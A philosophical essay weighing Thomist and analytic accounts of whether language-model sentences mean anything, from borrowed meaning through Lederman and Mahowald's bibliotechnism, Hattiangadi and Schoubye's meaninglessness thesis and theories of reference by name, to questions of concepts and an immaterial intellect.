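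According to the article's subtitle, the machine "means nothing" and the meaning is ours. This could mean that the machine does not mean anything by its sentences, or that the sentences have no meaning until we supply some. Only the first claim is necessary for the store view. Kurland, following the philosophers James Ross and Edward Feser, also holds that a computer does not even do syntax, which would make it harder to explain how meaning could pass through one.

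Kurland concedes that people have argued about Searle's room for almost fifty years without agreeing. He concludes that logic and experiment alone cannot settle the question, and that we should ask which underlying principles explain the most.

### The Vatican on tasks and thinking

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, holds that AI systems have sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". It still grants that these systems train on the results of human creativity, produce text that people cannot tell from human work, and find solutions that their programmers did not foresee.

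The Vatican departments argue that "intelligence" has different senses for people and machines. Engineers call a system intelligent when its responses are appropriate, however it arrives at them. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes grasping a truth directly as well as reasoning towards one, and it develops through sensation, emotion and life with other people. A system with no body has to rely on data, some of which records human experience. The departments list semantic understanding among the distinctly human capacities, and they conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

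Pakaluk could accept all of this, but it leaves open how a product's sentences come to mean anything. Sokolowski's flowers and his electric light are both products of human intelligence. For a Thomist, lacking a body also cannot by itself rule out understanding. Aquinas holds that angels have no bodies or senses and understand more than people do, because God gives them the intelligible species that a child has to abstract from phantasms. The question is whether training on text could give a model anything like an intelligible species, which the note does not discuss.

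### From photocopies to new sentences

The secular version of the store view has a more detailed account of meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls a language model a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting one to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), develop the idea as "bibliotechnism", from the Greek words for book and skill. They add the claim, which Gopnik had not spelled out, that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

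Harvey Lederman, a philosopher, and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", those marks have basic meaning, because someone with beliefs and intentions made them. The same words in a printed copy of the biography have derivative meaning. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's text can have only derivative meaning.

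Aquinas would draw the line elsewhere, between the inner word in the biographer's mind and the biographer's own handwriting. The handwriting has only borrowed meaning, because ink signifies by its relation to what someone conceives. So all the meaning that Lederman and Mahowald call derivative is borrowed, but so is some of the meaning they call basic.

The easiest case is a photocopy, which keeps the meaning of the original even if nobody supervises or intends the copying. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier that happened to be running, "Shakespeare" on the copy would still refer to the poet. The new marks only need the right causal connection to marks that someone meant.

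The next case is an n-gram model, an old and simple kind of text generator. It picks each word by checking which words followed the previous *n* − 1 words in its text:

p(next word) = (times the preceding words occur followed by that word) / (times the preceding words occur)

If "puppies cannot" occurs 50 times in an *n*-gram model's training text and "see" follows it 20 times, the model picks "see" with probability 0.4. When *n* is 1,000, almost every run of preceding words occurs only once, so the model copies its training text, and its sentences have derivative meaning for the same reason that photocopies do.

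When *n* is 1, the model ignores the preceding words and draws each word at random according to how common it is. Lederman and Mahowald say that each word still has derivative meaning, because the model in effect copies it from somewhere in the text, but that the string as a whole does not. The string is usually gibberish. If each word of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" made up one in a thousand words of the text, the model would produce that sentence about once in 10^15 attempts. Even then, the words would lack the "glue" that joins them into a statement, as they would if the wind happened to form them in sand.

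Models that predict each word from the one or two before it do slightly better. One of them might produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But only the verb connects "plays" with "Shakespeare" here, so Lederman and Mahowald think longer sentences from such models probably have no meaning as wholes.

They then imagine a program that takes a human sentence and replaces each name with another at random. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought it, but it clearly means something. The word "Plato" comes from one place and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure that joins them.

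Lederman and Mahowald propose that, in general, a new sentence can have derivative meaning if the process that produced it is causally sensitive to the right feature of the original text. A rough test is whether the process would reliably give outputs with the feature when the text has it, and outputs without it when the text does not. They choose intelligibility as the feature rather than grammaticality, because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Language models nearly always produce intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So their new sentences get the meanings of individual words from earlier uses of those words, and the glue from the intelligibility of the training text.

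By the same test, the fact that a model works on tokens, which Pakaluk emphasizes, does not affect what its sentences mean. A photocopier responds to patches of dark and light rather than to words, but its copies mean what the originals meant.

This account helps with the problem left by the logarithm table, that nobody understands a rule that determines what a language model will print. Every competent speaker of English does understand, in practice, how words and grammar determine what a sentence *would* mean if it appeared. That understanding is enough for a new sentence to signify an opinion that nobody holds, but it doesn't make the sentence an expression of someone's judgment, and for Aquinas truth in the proper sense begins with judgment.

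### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight played a critical part in the Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had used that name for him, so the name cannot have got its reference by copying.

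The example is inconclusive because much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, something besides these facts must determine that. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the name has no definite reference, and that readers only guess whom the description fits best.

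Their second example, which is harder to dismiss, is a model that draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a house out of slashes and underscores, calls the left window "Orla", and adds that Orla is below the roof. If the picture is new, no earlier writer can have referred to that window. Coding agents do something similar whenever they name a new function and use the name again later in the code.

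A defender has to find some other human being whose thoughts could give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

One possible source of meaning for a model's words is the people who rate its responses during later training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this feedback connects the model's words to the world. But base models, which lack this training, also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could also coin names well enough.

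The people who built the model are another possible source of meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that no one has ever thought of, and the display still refers to that temperature because the makers intended every reading to do so. The same is true of the logarithm table. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if "Orla" named a window only in the second team's copy. The objection seems right for ordinary words, which get their meaning from the whole community of speakers rather than from the builders. It is less clear for a new name, which no community uses yet.

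The reference might instead come from the user, who asks for a name and intends it to stand for whatever the model describes. They object by imagining a random process that happens to type the same request. The model gives the same answer, and the name still seems to them to refer. But by their own account, a randomly produced request is like writing made by the wind, and is not really a request. A defender could reasonably deny that the name refers to anything until somebody reads the answer.

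Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate for what gives a model's words meaning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a model's words can have meaning because of how an interpreter would understand them. This view risks counting too much as meaningful, since a passer-by can also understand a sentence that the wind made in sand. Cappelen and Dever can exclude that sentence because nobody gains knowledge from random marks. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded just like the English word "rain". People could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, yet the frog would not have said anything in English.

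A defender could combine the appeal to a possible reader with the account of copying, and say that a new name refers to something only if a reader could work out what it stands for and it occurs among words that descend, by the right kind of process, from words that people meant. The sentence in the sand and the frog's croak fail the second condition because neither descends from anyone's use of English. "Orla is below the roof" meets both conditions. This proposal also fits Aquinas's view that a sign depends both on the people who established the language and on someone who could come to know something by it. The reader need only be possible, as with an unread book.

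Lederman and Mahowald mention another option in a January 2024 draft of the paper. A model's text might be a natural sign, which has meaning without any language, as smoke is a sign of fire or, for Aquinas, urine is a sign of health. However, they could not find a good candidate for what the text would be a sign of. A model's sentences may indicate what people tend to write, but that does not explain what a sentence about a window means when no one has written about that window.

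Their own, much simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. In the draft, they say that examples like this are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, since the alternative is a "complex, contorted theory of derivative reference". In the published version, they are more cautious and make the conclusion depend on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

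If they are right, bibliotechnism is false by definition, but a Thomist store view might survive. Lederman and Mahowald stress that beliefs and intentions in this sense require neither consciousness nor intelligence, and say in the draft that spiders and rabbits have them. Aquinas accepts that a sheep perceives a wolf as dangerous and runs away, but he denies that the sheep has a universal concept of wolves. A Thomist could likewise grant that a model has whatever states explain its use of "Orla" and still deny that it has an inner word.

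### What a book does not do

The store view explains how a model can produce true sentences about puppies without having met one, since breeders and vets have met many and written about them. It also explains why a model's mistakes are meaningful sentences rather than noise. But an encyclopedia reader who wants to know whether kittens are also born blind has to turn to another page, while a model generates an answer. Chiang's comparison with a library allows for searching, but often there is no passage to find, as with 48,213,907, which nobody had written about.

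In his Daedalus essay, Sokolowski says that artificial intelligence "puts into motion the thinking that is embodied in writing". Defenders of the store view therefore have to add a moving part to their comparison with a book, and show that this part understands nothing. The Scheutz engine and the thermometers of its day had moving parts, and nobody thinks they understood numbers or heat. But their designers understood why the output would be right.

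Bibliotechnism does not fill this gap, because it explains meaning and not correctness. "Newborn puppies can see" and "Newborn puppies cannot see" are equally intelligible, and on Lederman and Mahowald's account both would get their meaning in the same way. Something else has to explain why the model prints the second, which is true. For puppies, it may be enough that the true sentence fits better with what people have written. For divisibility by 3, the model has to carry out a method, so it must store methods in a form it can carry out when someone asks a question, and not only as written descriptions like those in a cookbook.

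Aquinas's account of instruments offers a way to describe this. The user who types a question puts the model to work, as a cook does with fire, and the model then has a power that it lacks when no one is using it. But in Aquinas's example of the axe, the craftsman already has the plan of the couch in mind, whereas a user who asks about 48,213,907 does not have the answer. The writers of schoolbooks had the method but never saw the number, and the engineers who trained the model may have thought about neither. A defender of the view that the model is a store of human thought has to say that these people together supply what the craftsman supplies alone. That seems believable for a sum, where each contribution is easy to identify, but less so for a long original argument, such as a new mathematical proof.

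Training on checkable answers makes the difficulty worse, because it strengthens whatever methods succeed, even if no person has reasoned that way. A defender of Pakaluk's claim can argue that these methods still count indirectly as human thought, since people choose the problems and how answers are checked, or can limit the claim to what a model gets from text.

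## The case that a model's sentences lack even borrowed meaning

Suppose that after a model's training ends, a mining company builds a town in Colorado at 2,600 metres and names it Ostrel, a name that appears nowhere in the training text. A user tells the model about the town and asks at what temperature water boils there, and the model prints "Water boils in Ostrel at about 91 °C." The sentence is true, since the boiling point falls by roughly one degree for every 300 metres of altitude, but quite possibly nobody had ever thought it before.

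The author of an encyclopedia entry understood it before anyone printed it. Some philosophers think that a model's new sentences have no such author and so, unlike a book's, mean nothing, however useful they are to readers.

### The missing author

In question 62, in the translation on New Advent, Aquinas says that a voice can rouse a hearer's mind "inasmuch as it proceeds from a mental concept". He had no reason to consider words that no speaker had thought, but his remark suggests an argument about them:

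1. Words have meaning only if they proceed from a concept of what they state.
2. No human being had a concept of what the model's new sentence states.
3. The model had no such concept either.
4. So the model's new sentence has no meaning.

Premise 1 goes beyond what Aquinas wrote. He is explaining the power in a voice, and in the same question he describes things that signify without any such power. One is the leaden coin. Another is the book handed to a canon, a member of a cathedral's clergy, when he receives his post. The book signifies his appointment because the Church uses it that way, and nobody has to read it. So the sentence about Ostrel could be a sign even if it had no power to rouse a mind. But someone has to hand over the book. If it fell into a visitor's arms by accident, it would not make him a canon or signify that he was one. A critic can therefore use a narrower premise,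 that a sign means something on a particular occasion only if somebody uses it to mean that.

The theologian Paul Griffiths challenges this premise in The Lamp's *Ghosts and Dolls*, arguing that most human talk is fluent and comes without any accompanying thought. A theory that finds meaning only where a speaker has an inner "jewel" of meaning would therefore disqualify most of what people say. A Thomist can answer that a concept need not be an experience that accompanies the words. Aquinas allows that a priest whose mind wanders during a baptism still baptises, because of the intention he started with. But if a past concept can give words their meaning, it becomes easier to say that a model's words depend on concepts that people had when they wrote its training text.

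Premise 2 is true only if "concept" includes judgments. Plenty of people had the concept of boiling, and the user had heard of Ostrel, but nobody had joined the two in a judgment. If the user had asked "Does water boil below 95 °C in Ostrel?", then even the joining would have been the user's, who would have conceived the statement without yet holding it to be true. In his June talk, Pakaluk says that a model understands nothing and predicts the speech of people who understand. On that description, the sentence is what someone who understood would have said. For Aquinas, though, a merely possible speaker could not give an instrument any power.

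An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026) draws on Augustine to defend something like premise 3. For Augustine, knowledge originates in the mind, does not depend on signs and always comes with self-awareness. The essay concludes that language models do not produce meaning because they lack this inner state. But a printing press does not produce meaning either, and the pages it prints are still meaningful. The argument also needs a reason to think that a model fails to pass meaning on.

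### What "bat" means when nobody means it

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners take her to mean the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what "bat" meant depends partly on her intention, and her listeners' best guess does not override it. Many unambiguous words also depend on the speaker. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy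 of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

The argument also applies to every word, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intention does not have to be conscious or easy to put into words. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", which is close to Aquinas's claim that the outer word proceeds from the inner one.

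This extension is the weakest part of the case. A sentence with two possible readings and no speaker to choose between them is indeterminate, which is different from having no meaning. The prompt also usually settles the reading. In discussing "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases where a model's output is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt", but most chatbot output answers a prompt. The user's question about Ostrel determines which town is meant and which language is being used.

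To support their second premise, they point out that tokens are often fragments that do not match units of meaning. The same kind of network can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and they see nothing in it that registers what its vectors encode. Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any intentions a model had would be about tokens. Software also picks each token partly at random. When Sita gives directions to New York University, she chooses among different ways of saying the same thing, but a model can give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

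They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector, which attention then recalculates using the surrounding words. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea objects more generally that a step-by-step description of neurons firing would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. So a description of a model's parts that leaves out intentions does not show that the model has none, though this argument gives no reason to think it has any.

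### Borrowed names and logical words

Many philosophers think speakers can borrow a word's meaning from their community without knowing what fixes it. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano. Perhaps a model borrows the name "Peano" in the same way.

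Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing requires an intention too. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who made this account of names influential, observed that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Cappelen and Dever try to avoid requiring an intention by proposing that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. But millions of men are named Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of the information associated with that name in the training text, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training text. It has less force if the rule also covers information from the conversation, where the customer's name comes from the customer or the bank.

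Another proposal is that words get their meaning from how they relate to one another. People infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of them from "A and B". On this view, a model that follows the pattern means by "and" what people mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND-gate, an electrical circuit whose output voltage is high exactly when both of its inputs are high, follows the pattern too. They hold that the pattern gives the meaning of "and" only if it joins statements, so their reply depends on their earlier argument that a model makes none.

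### The ant and the photocopier

People do learn things from chatbots, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this as a kind of pretence. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would read it as a sentence while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this kind of meaning "ersatz" and think that readers give it to everything a model produces. Their account explains why people can understand the output, but it is less good at explaining why the output is so often right. An ant's trail would be right about a window only by luck, whereas the figure for Ostrel is right because of what people have written about altitude and boiling.

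Lederman and Mahowald would say that the sentence gets its meaning from that same writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings from this community would have the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that its output does not depend on what the training text means. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of *Silent Spring* whether the text was in English or in the other language, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. It is more natural to say that each copy means what its original means. Each model's sentences could likewise belong to the language of its training text.

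Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, denies that a model's output inherits meaning from its training text, because a model trained on grammatical nonsense would print fluent nonsense. But we would expect this if the output did get its meaning from the training text, so the example supports inheritance. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, hold that writing preserves only a trace of the writer's intentions, and that only human readers can restore the rest. They apply this to library books as well as to hard drives, so their argument does not show that a model's sentences have less meaning than a book's.

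### Chains, designers and conventions

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. On Kripke's account, somebody gives a thing a name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist with a false story about his birthplace. She can now ask who Obama is, although the only thing she has heard about him is untrue. In Koch's view, a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do when she learns it, but afterwards she only has to avoid forming a contrary intention. The original intention keeps the name attached to its bearer. A model's design does this instead, because engineers build models to continue the usage in their training text, and a model cannot decide to call an aardvark Napoleon.

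In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) objects that training does not treat posts as sentences. Wheeler compares it to using philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs, a task for which it doesn't matter what Kant was saying. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's account of its own training, which is weak evidence because the chatbot's replies include the caveat that they only summarise public documents. The comparison also understates what training preserves. A trained model can connect "Obama" with Hawaii and the presidency, which is more than a count of "and" preserves, and a causal chain from a name to its bearer can run through statistics as well as through conversation.

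Wheeler bases meaning on the designers' intentions instead. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. A thermostat that shows 70.3 °F displays a truth because its makers designed it to. Developers designed models to give true and relevant answers, so those answers can be true or false, and the names in them work like detailed descriptions. If an exact duplicate of a model came together by accident, without designers or training text, it would produce no truths.

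But the thermostat's makers decided what its digits stand for, while engineers who want a model to print true English sentences rely on the meanings English words already have.

Green thinks those public meanings are enough, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. "Crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk, even though most English speakers do not know the word. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks"), guided by Swahili grammar, without knowing what it means, and the words would keep their meaning. Dust that settled in the same shape would not form words, because Swahili grammar did not influence where it fell. Grammar does influence what a model prints, so its output consists of real words with their usual meanings.

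Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that a speaker must also intend the sounds to belong to the language, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go". This objection is odd coming from him, because in his own account a model's design takes the place of an intention, and Green could say the same. Koch's better objection is that if he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happens to have that name, he has not referred to the stranger.

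### The same town under each account

A second case shows where these accounts differ. Another user, who has never heard of the real Ostrel, asks for a story about an imaginary mountain town. The model makes up the name "Ostrel" and prints the same sentence about boiling water.

| Account | The user supplies the name | The model makes up the name |
|---|---|---|
| Missing author | No meaning, unless the user's concepts count | No meaning |
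| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Ersatz meaning only | Ersatz meaning only |
| Koch | Refers to the town, through the user | Does not refer to the town |
| Wheeler | A true answer of the kind the designers intended | Probably no truth about the town, since the task was to invent |
| Green | True of the town, in ordinary English | Seems to refer to the town by coincidence |

The name "Ostrel" is not in the training text, so that text cannot connect the model's use of it with the town in either case. In the first case, the link runs from the company to the user, and through the user's message to the answer. Koch allows for this, and notes that the reference lasts only for that conversation because most chatbots do not add users' messages to their training data. A web search that turned up the town's page would provide a similar link.

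The second case is a problem for Green, because both sentences are equally grammatical and grammar cannot connect only one of them with Colorado. Convention explains the words "water boils at about 91 °C" well, and they mean the same in both cases, but the name also needs a chain. With both convention and a chain, the sentence in the first case has borrowed meaning, even though no author thought it before the model printed it.

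### Concept or institution in the Thomist sources

The texts that favour the author's concept as the source of meaning include question 62, on the power in a voice, and question 16, where a spoken statement is true because it signifies a truth in some intellect. *The Interior Word as a Preamble and Analogy* (2025) adds question 34 of the *Summa*'s first part, where Aquinas holds that a concept is a "word" in the proper sense, not only by metaphor. According to the Church Life Journal, Thomists have given two main answers to modern doubts about whether language can represent things. One revives Aristotle's triangle of things, concepts and words, the other revives the theory of the inner word, and both give concepts a central place.

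The comparison of words with a bed, in the commentary on Aristotle, and the ruling on the priest who garbles word endings in a baptism both support the view that words have their meaning by public institution. So do the examples of the canon's book and the leaden coin.

The two sets of texts mostly concern different questions. Institution explains why a particular sound signifies a particular concept, while the passage on the voice explains how a speaker's words can act on a hearer. They conflict only if the concept has to belong to whoever or whatever produced the sentence. Question 62 comes closest to requiring this, but only for the power to rouse a mind, not for signification. A Thomist can therefore say that the sentence about Ostrel signifies by public institution, and that if no concept produced it, the user's understanding of it comes from the user's own mind.

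## The case that a model has more than borrowed meaning

Several philosophers think the model adds something of its own to the sentence about Ostrel, even if the sentence gets its meaning from English usage and the user's message. They disagree about how much it adds. The most modest version of this claim relies only on what Aquinas says about an axe.

### What an axe does by its own form

In question 62, Aquinas says that an axe cuts because of its sharpness, which belongs to its own form, but makes a couch because a craftsman uses it. A model produces answers because people use it, so it should also have an action of its own, as the axe has cutting.

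A model's proper action should be something that depends on its training, such as continuing a text in a way that fits it. Multiplication is most of what a computer does when it runs a model, but a network with random, untrained weights does just as much multiplying and prints gibberish. Similarly, an iron bar can weigh as much as an axe, but it cuts nothing because it has no edge. When a user asks whether 48,213,907 is divisible by 3, adding up the digits is part of the model's proper action.

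A smith gives the axe its edge, but the axe does the cutting. Similarly, everything in a model's weights could come from human writing, and the model could still do something that none of the writers did. But so far this shows only that the model contributes work, not that it contributes meaning. The Scheutz engine also had a proper action, adding, while its designers supplied the understanding of logarithms. Pakaluk could accept all of this. The phrase "in a way that fits it" is also a problem, because whether an answer fits a question depends on what both of them mean, and perhaps they mean it only to people. Defending a stronger view requires finding something in the model that is about puppies or boiling water in its own right.

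### Sorting particulars without an intellect

Aquinas thinks that animals can do much of this without any intellect. In question 78, he observes that a bird gathers straw because straw is useful for building a nest, although the bird cannot see or touch usefulness. He calls the inner sense that perceives such things the estimative power. In people, he calls the corresponding sense the cogitative power, or "particular reason". Peghaire (1943), in *A Forgotten Sense*, explains that the cogitative power recognises what is useful or harmful partly by instinct and partly by comparing cases, under the influence of reason.

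In his commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, Aquinas says that the cogitative power builds up experience by comparing particular cases. Someone who remembers that a medicine helped Socrates, Plato and many others with the same illness has experience. Knowing that the medicine helps everyone with that kind of illness is a further step that requires an intellect.

Training a network looks rather like the first stage. Each sentence changes the weights slightly, and after very many sentences the model handles a new one in the way that worked for similar ones. Aquinas also holds that the inner senses work through bodily organs, so a computer's being material is no reason to deny that it could do what they do.

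Thomists have suggested this comparison but have not developed it much. Stedman (2021), in *Cognitive Science Models*, argues that the Aristotelian and Thomist account of the mind can accommodate the findings of connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that uses neural networks. The theologian Edmund Michael Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, comes close to the comparison from the opposite direction, arguing that if people did not abstract universals from things, we would have evidence only that they recognise particulars and patterns, as other animals do.

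There are two problems with treating a model as a kind of inner sense. The first is that the inner senses are still senses, and a thing that feels nothing has none. *From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (2024), which compares human beings with animals, angels and AI systems, credits the systems with pattern recognition, learning and memory but denies them both feeling and understanding. The second is that the estimative power perceives things as good or bad for the animal itself. A wolf is dangerous to the sheep, but a low score in training is not obviously bad for the model in any comparable way. A defender could drop the word "sense" and claim only that the model does the same sorting and comparing as the inner senses. That is more plausible, but it removes much of the reason to think the results are about anything, since the sheep's perception is about the wolf partly because the sheep has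 seen one.

The comparison also leaves the model's general statements unexplained. "Newborn puppies cannot see" is about every newborn puppy, and a power that compares particulars could prepare someone for that thought but could not produce it. The generality would have to come from human language. Aquinas says that the cogitative power is better in people than its counterpart in animals because reason "overflows" into it. A model lacks the power of reason, but text written by people who have it might affect the model in a similar way. The model would then do its own sorting, but it would still borrow the universal part of the meaning.

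### Signs that lead to more signs

Poinsot thought that signs which people have to notice depend on a concept, since otherwise each sign would lead only to another. The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) saw nothing wrong with signs leading to further signs indefinitely. In his theory, a sign has an object and also an "interpretant", which is a further use of the sign to represent the same object. Legg's *Peirce and Generative AI* illustrates this with an imaginary case in which someone finds a bright pink beetle and names it *Lamprima roseata*. The name becomes a genuine sign only when other people start applying it to similar beetles. Its meaning can then grow as they learn more, just as physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", after they had split one.

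If meaning consists in further interpretation, it matters less who had the concept first, and a machine might do some of the interpreting. Legg gives the example of PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. It treats each link as a vote for the page it points to, and gives more weight to votes from pages that rank highly. The algorithm extracts a rating of the importance of every page on the web from links made by people who were not trying to produce one.

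Legg calls this the "Automated Interpretant Strategy" and thinks that language models take it much further. Even before the current models, programs assigned vectors to words according to the words around them, with this well-known result:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

That relation depends on how people wrote, but no writer set out to record it, so on Legg's view the machine has more meaning of its own than it does on the store view.

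Even so, Legg denies that today's models fully interpret signs. Words are symbols, which stand for things by convention. Peirce also recognised indices, such as a pointing finger, which have a real connection with their objects, and icons, such as maps, which share the structure of their objects. The person who finds the beetle uses an index to pick out the specimen, icons to describe its colour and habits, and eventually a symbol that covers the whole species. Legg thinks models have captured symbols but lack indices and icons.

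Her evidence about icons is dated. She counts logical form as iconic, and cites an early exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. According to Millière and Buckner, models have since become increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs, though they can still fail on small variations of familiar puzzles. The objection that models lack indices is more lasting, because better logic would not connect a model with any beetles.

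A Thomist can also ask what makes something an interpretant. A photocopier makes new marks from earlier ones, and nobody would call that interpretation. Legg requires indices, icons and a community of inquirers who keep testing their claims against the world. A Thomist would say that these matter because they help people form concepts, and that without someone who has a concept, PageRank's output is only a list of numbers.

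### The philosophical case for concepts

Many philosophers of mind see no need to choose between signs and concepts in this way, because they think a concept can be a state of a physical system. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state usually represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information.

These conditions are not enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. Philosophers usually solve this by appealing to the state's function. It evolved to help frogs catch flies, so it represents flies and is wrong when a bee causes it.

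Training could give functions to a model's states in a similar way, since it strengthens states that improve the output. For example, a state that tracks whether a subject is plural helps a model print "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". It is less obvious that predicting text could give a state the function of tracking anything about puppies. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can do so, because it selects states partly for helping the model give accurate answers. If they are right, a model could contain a state that is about puppies and can be wrong about them, whether or not anyone reads the output. That would be more than borrowed meaning, though it might still fall short of a concept in Aquinas's sense, since the frog has a state of this kind too.

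Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use a different theory, in which a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the phrase because they connect it with energy, friction and impossibility. People's writing reflects these connections, so a model can learn them from text. Millière and Buckner list several objections. Ned Block, who developed the theory, required the network of concepts to connect with both sensation and behaviour. If every connection contributes to a concept's meaning, any change of opinion about dogs also changes the concept of a dog, and hardly any two people have the same concept. Aquinas avoids this second problem by distinguishing what man is, which everyone who understands the word conceives, from what people go on to believe about man. But this distinction depends on his view that the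 intellect takes in a nature from things, and a theory of roles has no equivalent.

Some philosophers also challenge the assumption that understanding requires consciousness. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi point out that when the mathematician Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group, it had properties that nobody was yet aware of. They conclude that meaning has a structure of its own, and that language models can work with this structure without experiencing anything. The example supports the claim about structure better than the claim about models, because the definition of a group has the same unnoticed consequences when it is printed in a textbook, which does not understand groups.

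Cappelen and Dever earlier proposed ways for a model's words to have meaning without intentions. In 2025, as Millière and Buckner describe it, they made the much bolder claim that people can be justified in crediting a model with beliefs and intentions. Their argument is that people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, and that chatbot users find themselves saying, quite literally, that the chatbot answered. This gives users a good initial reason to believe that it did. But answering makes sense as an action only if whoever answers has suitable beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answered "Can newborn puppies see?" is also justified in crediting it with those beliefs and intentions.

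One worry is that a practice that is reliable with people may be unreliable with machines. Lazzari recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that assembled its replies from ready-made sentence fragments. People who tested it treated it as a trusted confidant, although they knew it was a program. ELIZA is weaker evidence against Cappelen and Dever than it seems, however. Its users overestimated how well it understood them, but someone who asked it about puppies would soon have noticed that it did not answer.

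The step from answering to believing is more vulnerable. If answering presupposes a whole network of mental states, a critic who has good reason to think that a model lacks intentions can conclude that it does not answer questions in the full sense, however natural it is to say that it does. People say that an answering machine took a call without inferring that it has beliefs. The argument therefore puts the burden of proof on the critic but cannot settle the question on its own.

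### From predication to an immaterial power

A much stronger conclusion seems to follow from Aquinas's own principles. In 2022, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA had developed a soul. Lazzari worked out how a Thomist might defend this:

1. Anything that predicates in syntactical language knows immaterial universal forms.
2. Anything that knows such forms has an immaterial power of knowing.
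3. Chatbots predicate in syntactical language.
4. So chatbots have an immaterial power of knowing.

To predicate is to say something of a subject. Someone who says "the book is blue" applies to one book a quality that any number of other things can share. Lazzari draws the first premise from Sokolowski and the philosopher David Braine, who treat this kind of speech as the clearest sign that people grasp universals. Other animals can produce signals in succession, but as far as anyone knows, none predicates.

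The second premise rests on Aquinas's view that matter ties a form to one individual. If so, a power that grasps blue as something common to books, skies and eyes cannot work through a bodily organ.

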